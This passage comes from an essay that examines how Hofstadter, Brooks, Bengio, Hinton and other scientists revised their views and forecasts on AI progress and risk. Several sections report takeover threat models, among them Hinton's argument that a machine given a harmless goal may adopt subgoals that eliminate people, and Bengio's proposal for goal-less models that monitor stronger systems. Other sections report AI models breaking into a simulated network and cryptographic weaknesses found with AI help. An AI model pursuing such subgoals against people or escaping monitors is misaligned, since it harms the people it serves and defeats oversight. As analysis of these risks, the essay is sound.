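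In early July he published another critical essay in The Atlantic. According to The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the "nature of truth"* (2023), it discussed a text that GPT-4 had generated in Hofstadter's voice about why he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He called the text "a travesty from top to bottom". He was baffled that so many insightful people, including friends of his, let such systems do their intellectual work. He warned that if enough people came to treat programs with no experience outside text as reliable authorities on the world, it would undermine the nature of truth.

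Then David Brooks telephoned him, and the column appeared on 13 July. Hofstadter told the columnist that ChatGPT was "scaring the daylights out of me" and that he was jittery almost every moment of the day. He also gave a better reason than he had given Kim. He has long held that understanding a situation means finding its essence, usually by analogy. For example, if you tell a columnist that you didn't read his column and he answers that he never wanted you to, you understand him by thinking of sour grapes. Hofstadter said that AI could not reliably do this two years earlier but now did it all the time.

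That is a serious concession, because analogy is at the centre of his theory. He was judging the machines by a standard he had set decades before. When he argued in 2018 and 2022 that programs did not understand, he printed his questions and their answers so that readers could try the questions too. But he published no test for the opposite conclusion, only his impressions, and he had just written two essays complaining about the same programs.

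Hofstadter's essays and interviews conflict less than they seem to. The essays are about whether people should let chatbots write for them now, and the interviews are about where the technology is heading. One can believe both that today's chatbots are unreliable and that their successors will surpass us. Hofstadter also told Kim about a bad ChatGPT proof that every number of the form 3*n* + 1 is odd (if *n* is 1, the number is 4), but he added that such nonsense was becoming rarer.

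But he also told Kim that a chatbot's words often carry meaning, and in the July essay he described a chatbot as "chatting randomly away at dazzling speed". These descriptions are hard to reconcile, and he seems to have been undecided about whether the systems were thinking.

### Three beliefs that cannot all be true

Hofstadter's trouble in 2023 came from three beliefs, each of which he had good reasons to hold.

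1. Anything that thinks must have roughly the complexity and architecture of a brain.
2. Large language models have nothing like that complexity or architecture.
3. Large language models think.

Up to 2022 Hofstadter concluded that systems such as ChatGPT did not think, because they lacked the complexity of a brain and he believed thinking required it. In the interviews of 2023 he accepted that they were thinking, at least to some degree, though he still believed they were much simpler than brains. He therefore had to give up the idea that thinking needs so much complexity, which he had admitted in 2002 that he held on faith. He told Kim that perhaps the human mind was not as mysterious or as impenetrably complex as he had imagined when he wrote his books.

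Hofstadter's account of meaning led him to conclude that the systems think. In the mid-1960s he wrote a program that produced random grammatical sentences, some of them very funny, and wondered how it differed from him. He decided that its words had no meaning because they did not track anything. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, he argued that symbols acquire meaning when they match things in the real world coherently and consistently over a long time. By 2023 ChatGPT's words seemed to him to do that a great deal. He told Kim that if there is meaning, there are ideas, if there are ideas, there is thinking, and if there is thinking, there is some degree of consciousness.

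Hofstadter's theory of meaning is more than forty years older than ChatGPT, so he did not invent it to suit ChatGPT, and that counts in its favour. The later steps of his argument are hasty, because the height of the mercury in a thermometer also tracks the temperature coherently and consistently, and nobody thinks that a thermometer has ideas. He could answer that thinking comes in degrees and that a thermometer has next to none, just as he told David Brooks that a bee has less consciousness than a dog and a dog less than a child. But then the argument shows only that ChatGPT is somewhere on the scale, and Hofstadter said that "we don't know where we are on that slippery slope".

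Hofstadter could have escaped the conflict by denying that the systems think, but he rejected that view when the columnist David Brooks argued for it by telephone. David Brooks said that chatbots were "piggybacking on human thought". In his view, people learn from love, loss and failure and put some of what they learn into words, which chatbots rearrange. By David Brooks's account, Hofstadter held that if a machine does these tasks in ways that make sense, we have no grounds for saying that it isn't thinking. David Brooks kept his view but held it "a lot less fervently".

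Hofstadter could also have denied that the systems are so simple. By a crude count, a human brain has about 100 trillion connections, nearly 600 times as many as GPT-3's 175 billion adjustable weights. That gap is large, but smaller than the one Hofstadter had seen between a brain and EMI, which he thought was thousands or even millions of times simpler.

Language models also loop when they generate text. A model writes a word, or part of a word, adds it to the text so far, and runs again from the bottom layer. A network with 100 layers can do 100 steps of computation in sequence in a single pass. If it writes a 300-word answer one word at a time, it can do up to 30,000, because each word affects every later pass. Later passes can also look up results stored during earlier ones, but cannot revise them. The process is a bit like thinking by writing notes and rereading them. Hofstadter did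 not discuss this loop with Kim, but it helps explain how a feed-forward network could do anything deep.

The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *LLMs and self-referentiality*, dismisses it as mere feedback rather than a strange loop. He points out that AI systems now outperform most people at most intellectual tasks that are well defined enough to judge, and that nobody had to build self-reference into them. They can talk about themselves because they learned to talk about everything. He compares this to an ordinary computer, which can run a program on that program's own code without being specially designed to do so. In his view, AI arrived by a route that readers of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* would have thought "far too cheap and simple".

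Aaronson anticipates the reply that a strange loop might emerge in a language model without anyone designing it. He grants that Hofstadter's book never said engineers would have to design one, but doubts that anyone who had not grown up on the book would find this a useful way to think about language models. The reply deserves a little more credit, because the book is about selves that arise from parts with no self in them, so Hofstadter's theory would lead us to expect an unplanned loop. In 2022 Hofstadter had also said to look for a system that is thoroughly familiar with its own habits and weaknesses. Researchers can check some of that, for example by asking a model which questions it will get wrong and then asking it those questions.

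Hofstadter could also have given up the belief about complexity more gently, by saying that human minds are as deep as he had always thought and that machines had found a shallower way to get many of the same results. He had said much the same about chess after Deep Blue's victory. In 2023 this argument would have protected his respect for people, but it would not have eased his fear of being overtaken, since a machine can surpass us whether or not its methods are deep.

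He probably could not use it because analogy, unlike chess, was central to his theory. When James Somers interviewed him for a New Yorker article in 2025, Hofstadter said that AI research was confirming many of his ideas, but that it also "takes away from the beauty of what humanity is". The blog post *The case for AI thinking* (2025) reproduces the passage. Somers had expected him to be excited that researchers might have found the mechanical account of thinking he had spent his career looking for, but found him "profoundly disappointed—and frightened". Hofstadter said that the mechanism of creativity had been his holy grail when he was young, but that he now wanted it to stay a mystery.

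### From 2493 to 2033

In June 2025 Horgan asked Hofstadter whether he took the idea of a singularity seriously, and he answered that it was "very possible". He said humanity might end up like cockroaches or amoebas, having created its own evolutionary successors. The whole of AI and its momentum now scared him, not just ChatGPT. He compared humanity to a driver who enters thick fog and speeds up because it is fun.

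Hofstadter then brought up his 1993 essay, "Who will be we, in 2493?" He had long since changed the year in the title to 2093, and he was now wondering whether to change it to 2033. The year in the title was originally 500 years away, then roughly 100, and with the new change it would be only eight.

These dates are a poor record of his forecasts. In September 2007, when the title had included 2093 for years, he told Cohen and Nir-Buchbinder that Kurzweil's vision was centuries away. Since 2093 was then only 86 years off, he would have been contradicting the title if it had been a forecast.

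The titles also ask who will count as "we" in a given year, which is a different question from when machines will overtake people. Hofstadter, who loves wordplay, changes one digit each time: 2493, 2093, 2033. If he wanted to keep doing that and bring the date closer, he could choose only years ending in 3, so the title could have been accurate to within a decade at best. In the same answer he told Horgan, "I can't give a time frame".

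The guesses he gave Kim are better evidence because they were about how soon machines would eclipse people, and 2033 falls between them. The titles do suggest that his sense of urgency began to grow long before ChatGPT. He cut 400 years within a few years of 1993, around the time of EMI and Deep Blue, and in 2025 he was thinking of cutting another 60.

### The letter about sentient chatbots

Meanwhile, people were writing to Hofstadter to say that their chatbots had become conscious. He had received dozens of these emails in a year or two, many of them treating recursion as "some kind of holy grail". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of large language models, published one of Hofstadter's replies in *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?* (2025). Hofstadter tells his correspondent, kindly but firmly, that nothing in the chatbot's text "resembles genuine reflection, genuine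 thinking".

One reason was that the passages contained equations such as "Alignment x Love = Awakening", and he could not see what multiplying those things might mean. The passages also sounded to him like science-fiction stories about conscious robots, and language models have absorbed thousands of such stories. He found them too fluent as well, writing that "the glibness is the giveaway." He wrote that being an "I" is about having experiences in the physical world, including suffering, joy, curiosity and the fear of death. He warned his correspondent about the power of the ELIZA effect on intelligent people.

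The letter is compatible with his fear of a singularity. As Chalmers argued, a singularity depends on what machines do, not on whether they understand it. Nor would the machines need to fear death. The ELIZA effect can make empty talk about consciousness seem profound, but it does not explain away his fear, because it cannot make a wrong proof correct or a losing chess position a winning one.

The letter is harder to reconcile with what Hofstadter had said in 2023. Somers offers one way to do it. Newport writes in *When it Comes to AI* that Somers defines thinking as using a "compressed model of the world" to predict what will happen. On that definition, a chatbot can think and understand without having an inner life, which Somers does not believe it has. But Hofstadter had told Kim that where there is thinking there is some consciousness. If he still believes that, he cannot say that a chatbot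 thinks but has no consciousness. By the same argument, if chatbots have no consciousness at all, they do not think, have no ideas, and mean nothing by their words.

Reading the letter as a judgment only of the passages in front of Hofstadter avoids this, since people who can think also write a lot of empty prose. A chatbot that produces nonsense about recursion when a user encourages it might still do something like thinking when it explains a joke. But Hofstadter did not draw that distinction. He wrote that language models "glibly bat around phrases concerning anything under the sun", which sounds like his articles of 2018 and 2022. He probably remains certain about the danger but goes back and forth on whether language models think.

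He attached a piece based on his 1997 book *Le Ton beau de Marot*, in which a program called AMT talks in a way that he would accept as evidence of genuine thought. He mentioned in passing that the piece was in the training data of all the chatbots his correspondent was using. This makes it a poor test, because a chatbot that talked like AMT might only be imitating Hofstadter.

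## Brooks's forecasts against the record of AI since 2023

Hofstadter gave dates when interviewers pressed him, and often took them back immediately. On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks posted a list of dated forecasts about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to score it every New Year's Day until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. His forecasts about robots and cars have held up well so far, but the list hardly covers the kind of software that changed Hofstadter's mind.

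### Forecasts with dates

Brooks complained that people could make wild predictions about AI because nobody held them responsible for being wrong. To make his own predictions checkable, he used three labels. "No earlier than" a year means the event will not happen before that year, and "by" a year means it will have happened by then. "Not in my lifetime" means not before 2050.

Brooks based his dates on how far each technology had already been developed. If nobody had shown it working in a laboratory, he assumed that it was a very long way off, even if physics allowed it. If there were only prototypes, he assumed that it was a long way off. If a version was already in wide use and needed only improvement, he thought it might arrive fairly soon. He then allowed extra time for adoption, and admitted that he tended to allow too little. For example, engineers finished a new internet addressing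 standard in 1996, when the old one was already running short of addresses. Using his method, he would have expected a complete switch by about 2010, but at the end of 2017 the new standard carried only between 2 and 20 per cent of traffic, depending on the type.

Most of his AI forecasts are about particular jobs, such as delivering parcels, or about fashions in the field. Three are about minds:

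- An AI system with an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse, for which no day repeats another: no earlier than 2030.
- A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog: no earlier than 2048.
- A robot with any real idea of its own existence, or of the existence of humans as a six-year-old understands them: not in his lifetime.

These forecasts are the closest Brooks came to dating the singularity. He expected "point solutions for a long, long time to come" rather than a general intelligence that could suddenly do everything. He wrote that researchers were less than 1 per cent of the way to human-level intelligence and physical ability. He admitted that he had made up the number, and apologised because it might well be ten or more times too high.

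The sequence of mouse, dog and child fits Brooks's argument from the 1980s and 1990s that moving and sensing are the hard part of intelligence. If machines have to reach those levels in order, one that cannot match a mouse is far from matching a mathematician. But a program might prove theorems or find flaws in software without having anything like a mouse's life, and Brooks made no forecast about either task. His wording is also loose. He said he would need a whole new post to explain the mouse. A reader pointed out that a robot that only has to *seem* like a dog can take short cuts, and guessed that within five years people might enjoy a robot's company as they enjoy a pet's.

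### What the scoring rewards

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*, Brooks (2023) marks a "no earlier than" forecast green, for accurate, if its year arrives and the event has not already happened. The forecast stays green whether the event happens the following year or never. Brooks sometimes adds a blue mark later to show that he was too optimistic, but the forecast can prove too pessimistic only if the event happens before the forecast year.

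A forecast that a technology will not arrive before a certain date is easier to get right when the date is near. If a technology has a 5 per cent chance of arriving in any given year, someone who says it will not arrive within three years has an 86 per cent chance of being right (0.95³). The chance falls to 54 per cent for twelve years and 21 per cent for thirty. The distant forecasts are therefore riskier, and Brooks has not yet had to score his forecasts about the mouse, the dog and the six-year-old.

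In July 2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) closed seven forecasts early and left 19 open, five of them "not in my lifetime". Six of the seven were "no earlier than" forecasts, and he was right about all six. He was wrong about the other, that tourists would be making suborbital flights more than once a week *by* 2026.

Two of the seven were about robots. In 2018 Brooks had said that before 2028 no robot would help elderly people with several physical tasks or carry parcels from a van to inside the front door. He closed both forecasts because he had seen no real progress in more than eight years. Nobody had reliably demonstrated even one of the elder-care tasks, such as helping somebody out of bed. Closing them early is safe with eighteen months to go, but a lack of visible progress is a poor guide over longer periods. In January 2021, for example, Brooks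 could see no real candidate for the next big thing in AI, and within two years ChatGPT was widely discussed.

A "no earlier than" forecast is still useful when other people are naming earlier dates, and Brooks's forecasts about cars were far more accurate than the carmakers'. In 2017 carmakers, their suppliers and taxi companies were promising cars that would drive themselves within a few years. Brooks (2024) counted 17 of these promises that had fallen due, and the companies had kept none. In 2018 he also offended some readers by saying that electric cars would not reach 30 per cent of US sales before 2027. Their share in 2025 was below 8.5 per cent.

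### His response to GPT-4

At the start of 2023, a month after ChatGPT appeared, Brooks told people to calm down. He wrote that large language models "may find a niche" but were not the foundation for generally intelligent systems, and that their novelty would wear off.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March. In *What Will Transformers Transform?*, Brooks wrote that such systems "cannot reason" and have no model of the world, only correlations between words. He repeated an example in which somebody told ChatGPT that a table did not fit in a car because "it" was too small. ChatGPT said that the table was too small, then agreed that a smaller car might help. Brooks had also asked ChatGPT how to make a program he had worked on for more than thirty years run on a new type of Mac, and it gave confident instructions that did not work.

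Brooks made nine predictions for the years up to 2030. He was right that language models would make it easier to build software resembling existing software. His prediction that nobody will use the real power of language models in a viable robot is bold and still open. Others are hard to get wrong, such as his prediction that people will build surprising things with these models, "both good and bad".

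In 1990 Brooks had argued that language and reasoning would be fairly simple once a creature could move and sense. GPT-4 fit this theory poorly because it wrote fluent English without a body. KOAA's *Researcher Rodney Brooks says current AI intelligence is overrated* quotes him conceding to *IEEE Spectrum* that large language models are "a little surprising". He concluded that much of human language must be produced by rote. In the same interview, quoted in Tangermann's *AI Expert Says ChatGPT Is Way Stupider Than People Realize*, he said that the models are good at saying what an answer should sound like, which is different from what it should be.

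Brooks kept his theory of intelligence and decided that language requires less intelligence than he had thought. Hofstadter had reacted to Deep Blue in much the same way, by deciding that chess was more mechanical than he had believed. Brooks's conclusion is plausible for small talk and form letters, but much less so for a correct proof of something nobody has proved before.

Brooks wondered whether he was wrong. He listed some two dozen waves of excitement about AI that he remembered, from the search programs of the 1960s to Watson, IBM's quiz-show champion. He had been right to discount the earlier ones, but he said that "perhaps" he was now "just pattern matching" and had become a grumpy old man who thought he had seen it all.

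### Results that arrive in another form

In the January 2026 scorecard Brooks asked whether he had seen large language models coming, and answered "No and yes." In 2018 he had predicted that the next big thing in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that somebody had already published papers on it. Language models came to dominate the field in 2023, and "Attention Is All You Need" had introduced their basic design in June 2017. But he had no idea that it would be language models. Even after ChatGPT came out, he thought it might be "neuro-symbolic" AI, which combines neural networks with the explicit symbols of older programs.

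A problem with counting this as a success is that large language models are deep learning. In January 2022 Brooks had seen two or three candidates for the next big thing but had not counted them, because they all came out of deep learning. By that standard ChatGPT should not count either. But he had told a reader in 2018 that deep learning would remain useful and that only the hype would move on, to a new "poster child" for AI. Language models fit that description well, so he predicted this shift correctly, though with some luck, as he admitted in 2024.

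He treated driverless taxis more strictly. In his 2018 list, he predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Brooks (2025) acknowledged that Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, already had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early. But he put the forecast in a new category, "hemming and hawing", rather than marking it wrong. The category was for cases in which something seems to have happened but companies have not delivered what they promised. He objected that Waymo's cars rely on people in a remote centre for advice.

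That reliance became obvious on 20 December 2025, when a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars sent so many requests for confirmation that its staff fell behind, and waiting cars blocked junctions. When Hiltzik (2026), a columnist for the *Los Angeles Times*, wrote about the scorecard, Waymo told him that its software always controls the car and that staff only help it choose between possible paths.

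Brooks has a good economic point, since driverless taxis were meant to avoid paying people to help drive them. But if a car takes a passenger to a restaurant with nobody in the driver's seat, most people would call it a driverless taxi.

In July 2026 he agreed to count cars with remote helpers when judging a different forecast, that 50 of the 100 biggest US cities would not have such services before 2028. This made the forecast only slightly easier to refute, because Waymo served just five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. Under the same definition he would probably have to mark the 2032 forecast wrong, but he left it open. He could still argue that Waymo does not offer arbitrary drop-off points. In August he complained that one of its cars had left him somewhere other than his house, despite more than twenty minutes on the line with customer support.

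Brooks sometimes judges his own forecasts to be wrong. He had expected conversational agents with long-term context to be in use by 2025, and in January 2026 he said he had been too optimistic, because language models lacked a proper memory of past events. Many users would have given him at least partial credit, since OpenAI had added a memory feature to ChatGPT in 2024.

### Twenty years to scale up

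In August 2026, Brooks argued in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that people forecast badly because they confuse four different speeds. A research idea takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer. For example, the first mathematical model of a neuron dates from 1943, but neural networks did not take over image labelling until 2012. Hype spreads within months. A well-engineered product takes decades to reach mass adoption, and technologies that reshape the world economy do so only after more than fifty years of wide use.

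Brooks wrote that even software, which costs nothing to copy, "typically takes 20 years or more to scale up", because businesses wait to see how it works for others and many people do not want to change how they work. His example was the operating system Linux, which dates from 1991 and which Microsoft did not adopt until 2012.

ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In September 2026, OpenAI said in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. That is mass adoption in less than four years. Brooks could object that a chatbot that makes things up is not yet a well-engineered product, so the twenty years have not begun. But if a product can reach a billion people before the twenty years begin, the rule no longer helps predict how quickly people will adopt new software.

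He has a better reply, which is that people can start using a technology well before it changes the economy. Anyone can open a chatbot in a minute, while a company may need years to reorganise its work around one. The researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads did not rise to match. At the upper figure, programmers were doing about 2.2 times as much coding for each release. Writing code faster evidently does not remove the other obstacles to finishing a product and finding people who want it. Brooks has this sort of delay in mind, although 30 per cent more releases is a large change for any industry in a few years.

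Revenue is harder to dismiss than user numbers. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored eighteen months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the companies had reached $100 billion by July. But that is only about a thousandth of the world's yearly output, so it doesn't yet contradict Brooks's claim that AI will take fifty years to reshape the economy.

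Todd also found that AI experts had been too cautious and that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. In January 2025, Brooks had told readers to remember the carmakers' failed promises whenever they read that language models were about to take people's jobs. But the leaders of AI companies were much more accurate than the carmakers had been, at least on the measures Todd scored. Brooks had not forecast revenue or test scores, so nobody can rank him against the experts and company leaders. But he too underestimated language models, saying in 2023 that they might find a niche and in 2024 that another AI winter, a collapse in funding and interest, might be just around the corner.

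When a reader of the August essay asked whether adoption was getting faster, perhaps taking only ten years, Brooks replied that there was no reason to think this time was different. He compared the reader to people who want to be alive when Jesus returns, and ended, "You are wrong." Yet in his January scorecard he wrote that the deployment of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket had astonished him. The rocket launched 46 times in its first eight years, and the total had reached 582 eight years later. Brooks calculated annual growth of 38 per cent, which he called very high for any complex technology.

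### Mathematics and computer security

Brooks wrote in 2023 that language models would not produce original work by themselves, however large they became, and that some other kind of engine attached to them would have to supply the originality. In January 2025 he added that AI was not about to replace scientists or eliminate coding as a job.

Todd, who was more bullish than most forecasters, had expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94 per cent by September. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about how closely computers can approximate the best solution to hard optimisation problems, along with a formal version for the proof checker Lean. Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the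 conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction.

AI made similar progress in computer security. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a proposed US standard for digital signatures. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that the work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

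Brooks's July and August posts predate the proof and the Institute's report, and do not discuss AI in mathematics or security. But his statement that these systems cannot reason does not fit what their successors did in 2026. He could say that the newer systems are not plain next-word predictors, since developers also give them tools and train them to work through problems at length. He had expected developers to surround language models with "lots of mechanism", though mainly to keep them under control. But if any extra training or tool counts as the other engine, no achievement could show he was wrong about originality.

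Brooks's statement about scientists has held up better. A researcher worked with the model on HAWK, and a program can solve famous problems without doing everything a scientist does.

### Why robots and software differ

Brooks has a rule that robots need at least ten years of steady improvement after a laboratory demonstration before they work 99.9 per cent of the time, and another ten years for each additional nine of reliability. A care robot that performs a hundred tasks a day at 99.9 per cent reliability would fail about once every ten days, and one failure could break somebody's hip.

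A program looking for a proof can fail on almost every attempt and still find one. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3 per cent. A proof checker can pick out a correct proof from the failures. Hackers can also often keep trying until something works. AI could therefore become formidable in mathematics and computer security while remaining much too unreliable to work in a nursing home.

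Robots also improve more slowly for physical reasons. Engineers could keep shrinking chips because they only have to distinguish a 0 from a 1, but a motor has to move a weight. Brooks thinks engineers might halve a motor's size once by removing waste, but certainly not twice if the robot must lift the same load. In January 2026 he knew of no laboratory demonstration of a home robot that could navigate a cluttered house and manage even a single step.

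Brooks's record is good evidence against Moravec's timetable, in which robots can reason by 2040 and later replace people in every essential task, and against any doom forecast that needs robots to run the world's factories soon. It is much weaker evidence about Good's intelligence explosion, which could begin with software that is good at writing better software. Brooks's arguments about deployment would still apply if every improvement needed new chips and power stations, because people have to build those, but not if the improvements ran on existing computers.

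Brooks's newer forecasts, set out in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* in April 2025, come slightly closer to this question and run to the start of 2036. He expects the successful quantum computers to simulate physical systems directly, and Waymo and Amazon's Zoox to decide the fate of self-driving cars in the United States. He thinks the dexterity of robots in use will still be "pathetic" compared with that of human hands, and that useful language models will need a lot of machinery to constrain them.

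The remaining forecast is about neural networks, which still use a simple model of a neuron that researchers had developed by 1960. Brooks expects several promising replacements for that model by 2036 but no clear winner, although the high cost of training today's networks creates an enormous financial incentive to find one. If AI systems became very good at AI research, their owners would want them to solve this problem, so a clear winner before 2036 would count against his view that research moves slowly. The lack of one would not prove him right, because AI systems might also improve themselves by finding better ways to train existing networks.

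## Why other senior scientists changed their minds or did not

Brooks and Hofstadter saw the same programs appear but changed their views in opposite directions. Other senior scientists divided in much the same way, although most had started with a shared view. A panel of leading AI researchers recorded that view in 2009, shortly before deep learning became the dominant approach in the field.

### The profession's view in 2009

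In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) commissioned a panel to study AI's long-term effects on society. AAAI asked the panel to consider the loss of human control, and named Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's singularity as the sources of the idea. The 25 members included the machine-learning researchers Andrew Ng and Tom Mitchell, and Thrun, who had spoken at the first Singularity Summit. Brooks, Hofstadter, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky were not members.

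Most of the panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), the two chairs' interim report, described "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. The group that studied these questions suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were, and explaining "the overall comfort of scientists in this realm". But members also wanted more research on how to verify what complex systems will do, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion".

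The chairs gave no figure for how unlikely these outcomes were and no argument against Good's reasoning. They mentioned that AI researchers found progress "somewhat disappointing in its pace". Slow progress was a fair reason to expect nothing dramatic soon, but Good's argument does not depend on timing.

Another group on the panel was more cautious about crime. Its members knew of no attacks that used AI, but they could easily imagine malicious software that learned and reasoned about its victims. They recommended working on defences before such software appeared.

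About five years later, in a talk called *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman reported that a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds. His main explanation was that machines had begun to see and hear. Programmers had spent decades writing software that could plan and reason about a scene if somebody described it first, and now the machine could produce the description itself. Selman also took the success of deep learning as evidence for Moravec's view that slow hardware had mainly been what held AI back. Deep learning's core ideas dated from the mid-1980s, but many researchers had given up on them, and people in the field had not predicted that they would work with far more computing power and data.

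Other panel members reacted differently, and the panel's consensus had begun to weaken years before ChatGPT. Tom Mitchell told The New Yorker for *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) that he no longer felt, as he had 25 years earlier, that there were "gaping holes" in what researchers knew. Oren Etzioni, who ran a large AI institute in Seattle, granted that he might be wrong about the pace of progress but said, "I am a scientist. Show me the evidence."

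### Bengio

Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's top prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. In *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, Knight (2016) asked him whether AI might start improving itself and become hard to control. Bengio answered, "It's not how AI is built these days." He said machines learned slowly, from millions of examples, and only in specialised ways. He was more worried that people would misuse AI, for example in weapons or manipulative advertising.

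He also said he would change his mind about whether machines understood language if they could read a paragraph and answer any question about it reasonably, as a person would. He said they were "still far from that".

Bengio explained his later change in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an August 2023 essay. Before ChatGPT, he had thought human-level AI was "decades to centuries away". He had read a draft of *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book in which the AI professor Stuart Russell warns that people may lose control of machines whose goals differ from theirs. Bengio understood the argument but continued his research because he thought the danger was far off.

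When ChatGPT appeared, he first looked for its failures, as Hofstadter and Brooks did with the language models they tried, and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed by how rarely it failed. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, although he thought its developers had probably changed little except the amount of computing power, training and data. This undermined his papers arguing that neural networks lacked some ingredient needed for deliberate reasoning. He had also spent more than two years on a method that might supply that ingredient, so he had reason to think the remaining gap was small. His new estimate for human-level AI was 5 to 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence.

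Bengio also adopted Hinton's argument that digital machines can share what they learn far faster than people can. Speech carries about 39 bits a second. If each of GPT-3's 175 billion weights takes 16 bits, conveying all 2.8 trillion bits at that rate would take about 2,300 years. A network connection carrying ten billion bits a second would take less than five minutes. The comparison somewhat overstates the machines' advantage, since two people who already know a lot can convey a new idea in a sentence. But thousands of copies of one program can each study something different and then pool the results, which no group of people can do.

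Bengio told The New Yorker Radio Hour in 2023 that it is "more psychologically comfortable" for researchers to believe their work is good for humanity. In an open letter in the online publication Transformer on 8 October 2026, he wrote that he had fallen into "motivated reasoning" himself, believing whatever let him keep doing the work he loved, until ChatGPT made this impossible (Bengio, 2026).

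The letter urged people who put safety first to leave the frontier AI companies. Bengio accepted that staff there have more information and resources than outsiders, but argued that their safety work was not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with the goal of releasing the next model. The obvious objection is that the companies would be left with the people who worry least about safety. LawZero, the non-profit organisation Bengio founded in 2025, offered those who left somewhere else to go. It had just received commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany, and he wrote that it needed time and "people like you".

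His hopes for LawZero make him more optimistic than his warnings suggest. Fortune (2026) describes his plan for a core model with no goals of its own, which would only make honest predictions about the world and could monitor more powerful systems. In the October letter he said he had "never been more confident" that people were on a path to AI they could control. He fears that companies will build something dangerous before anyone develops it.

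### Hinton

Hinton had considered the danger distant more than he had denied it. In 2015, while working at Google, he told Bostrom at a Royal Society conference in London that he expected AI "no sooner than 2070". According to The New Yorker, he thought governments would use it to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why he was still doing the research, and Hinton replied that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". When the reporter asked whether people could control such a machine, Hinton said that less intelligent things did not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones.

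In May 2023 Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely. In an interview quoted by Fortune (2023), he said "I have suddenly switched my views" on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*, he had long considered neural networks inferior to brains and had thought they might need up to 50 years to outsmart us. He now tentatively said 5 to 20 years.

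Like Hofstadter, Hinton mainly changed his predicted date. He had much better reason than Hofstadter to expect neural networks to succeed, because he had argued for them since at least 1983, when the journalist Robert Wright interviewed him. But Wright (2026), in *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983*, doubts that even Hinton saw in 1983 how far the method could go.

Hinton has since brought the date closer again. In September 2026 he told the BBC that he now thought a catastrophe was possible within ten years or less, according to *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix). He thought a 10 per cent chance of human extinction was not an unreasonable estimate, but added that nobody knows how to make such an estimate. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that such figures had no basis in science. According to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026),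 Hinton replied that he was trying to convey a serious risk, not to predict anything, and that you would not get into a car if someone told you it had a 10 per cent chance of rolling over.

Huang is right that nobody can calculate the figure, but he needs a separate reason to think the true risk is low.

In the same interview, Hinton listed the blows to human pride from Copernicus and Darwin, as Brooks had in 2002, and added that humans would soon no longer be the only intelligent beings. He thinks people have only a few years to adjust to "alien beings". He was still using that phrase in November in Kennedy (2026), *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*.

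Hinton and Bengio fear something more specific than Hofstadter, who fears that people will stop mattering. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports Hinton's argument that a machine given a harmless goal may adopt subgoals that lead it to get rid of people. A specific fear like that can lead to a remedy. Hinton and Bengio joined some 400 scientists in October 2026 in calling for an international regulator, while Hofstadter has proposed nothing.

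### Mitchell, LeCun and Kaplan

Melanie Mitchell heard Hofstadter's fears directly, at the 2014 Google meeting and afterwards, but did not come to share them. She concluded in her 2019 book that people tend to overestimate progress in AI and underestimate the complexity of their own intelligence. Hofstadter had taught her a similar view, which she still held after he had begun to doubt it.

She also read Russell's *Human Compatible*, the book that Bengio had found convincing but remote. In a *New York Times* article that October, she objected to its picture of a machine more intelligent than people in every way that still misunderstands what they want. She thought intelligence could not be separated so neatly from common sense and values. In June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT appeared, she and LeCun argued against Bengio at a public debate in Toronto, saying that AI did not threaten human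 existence.

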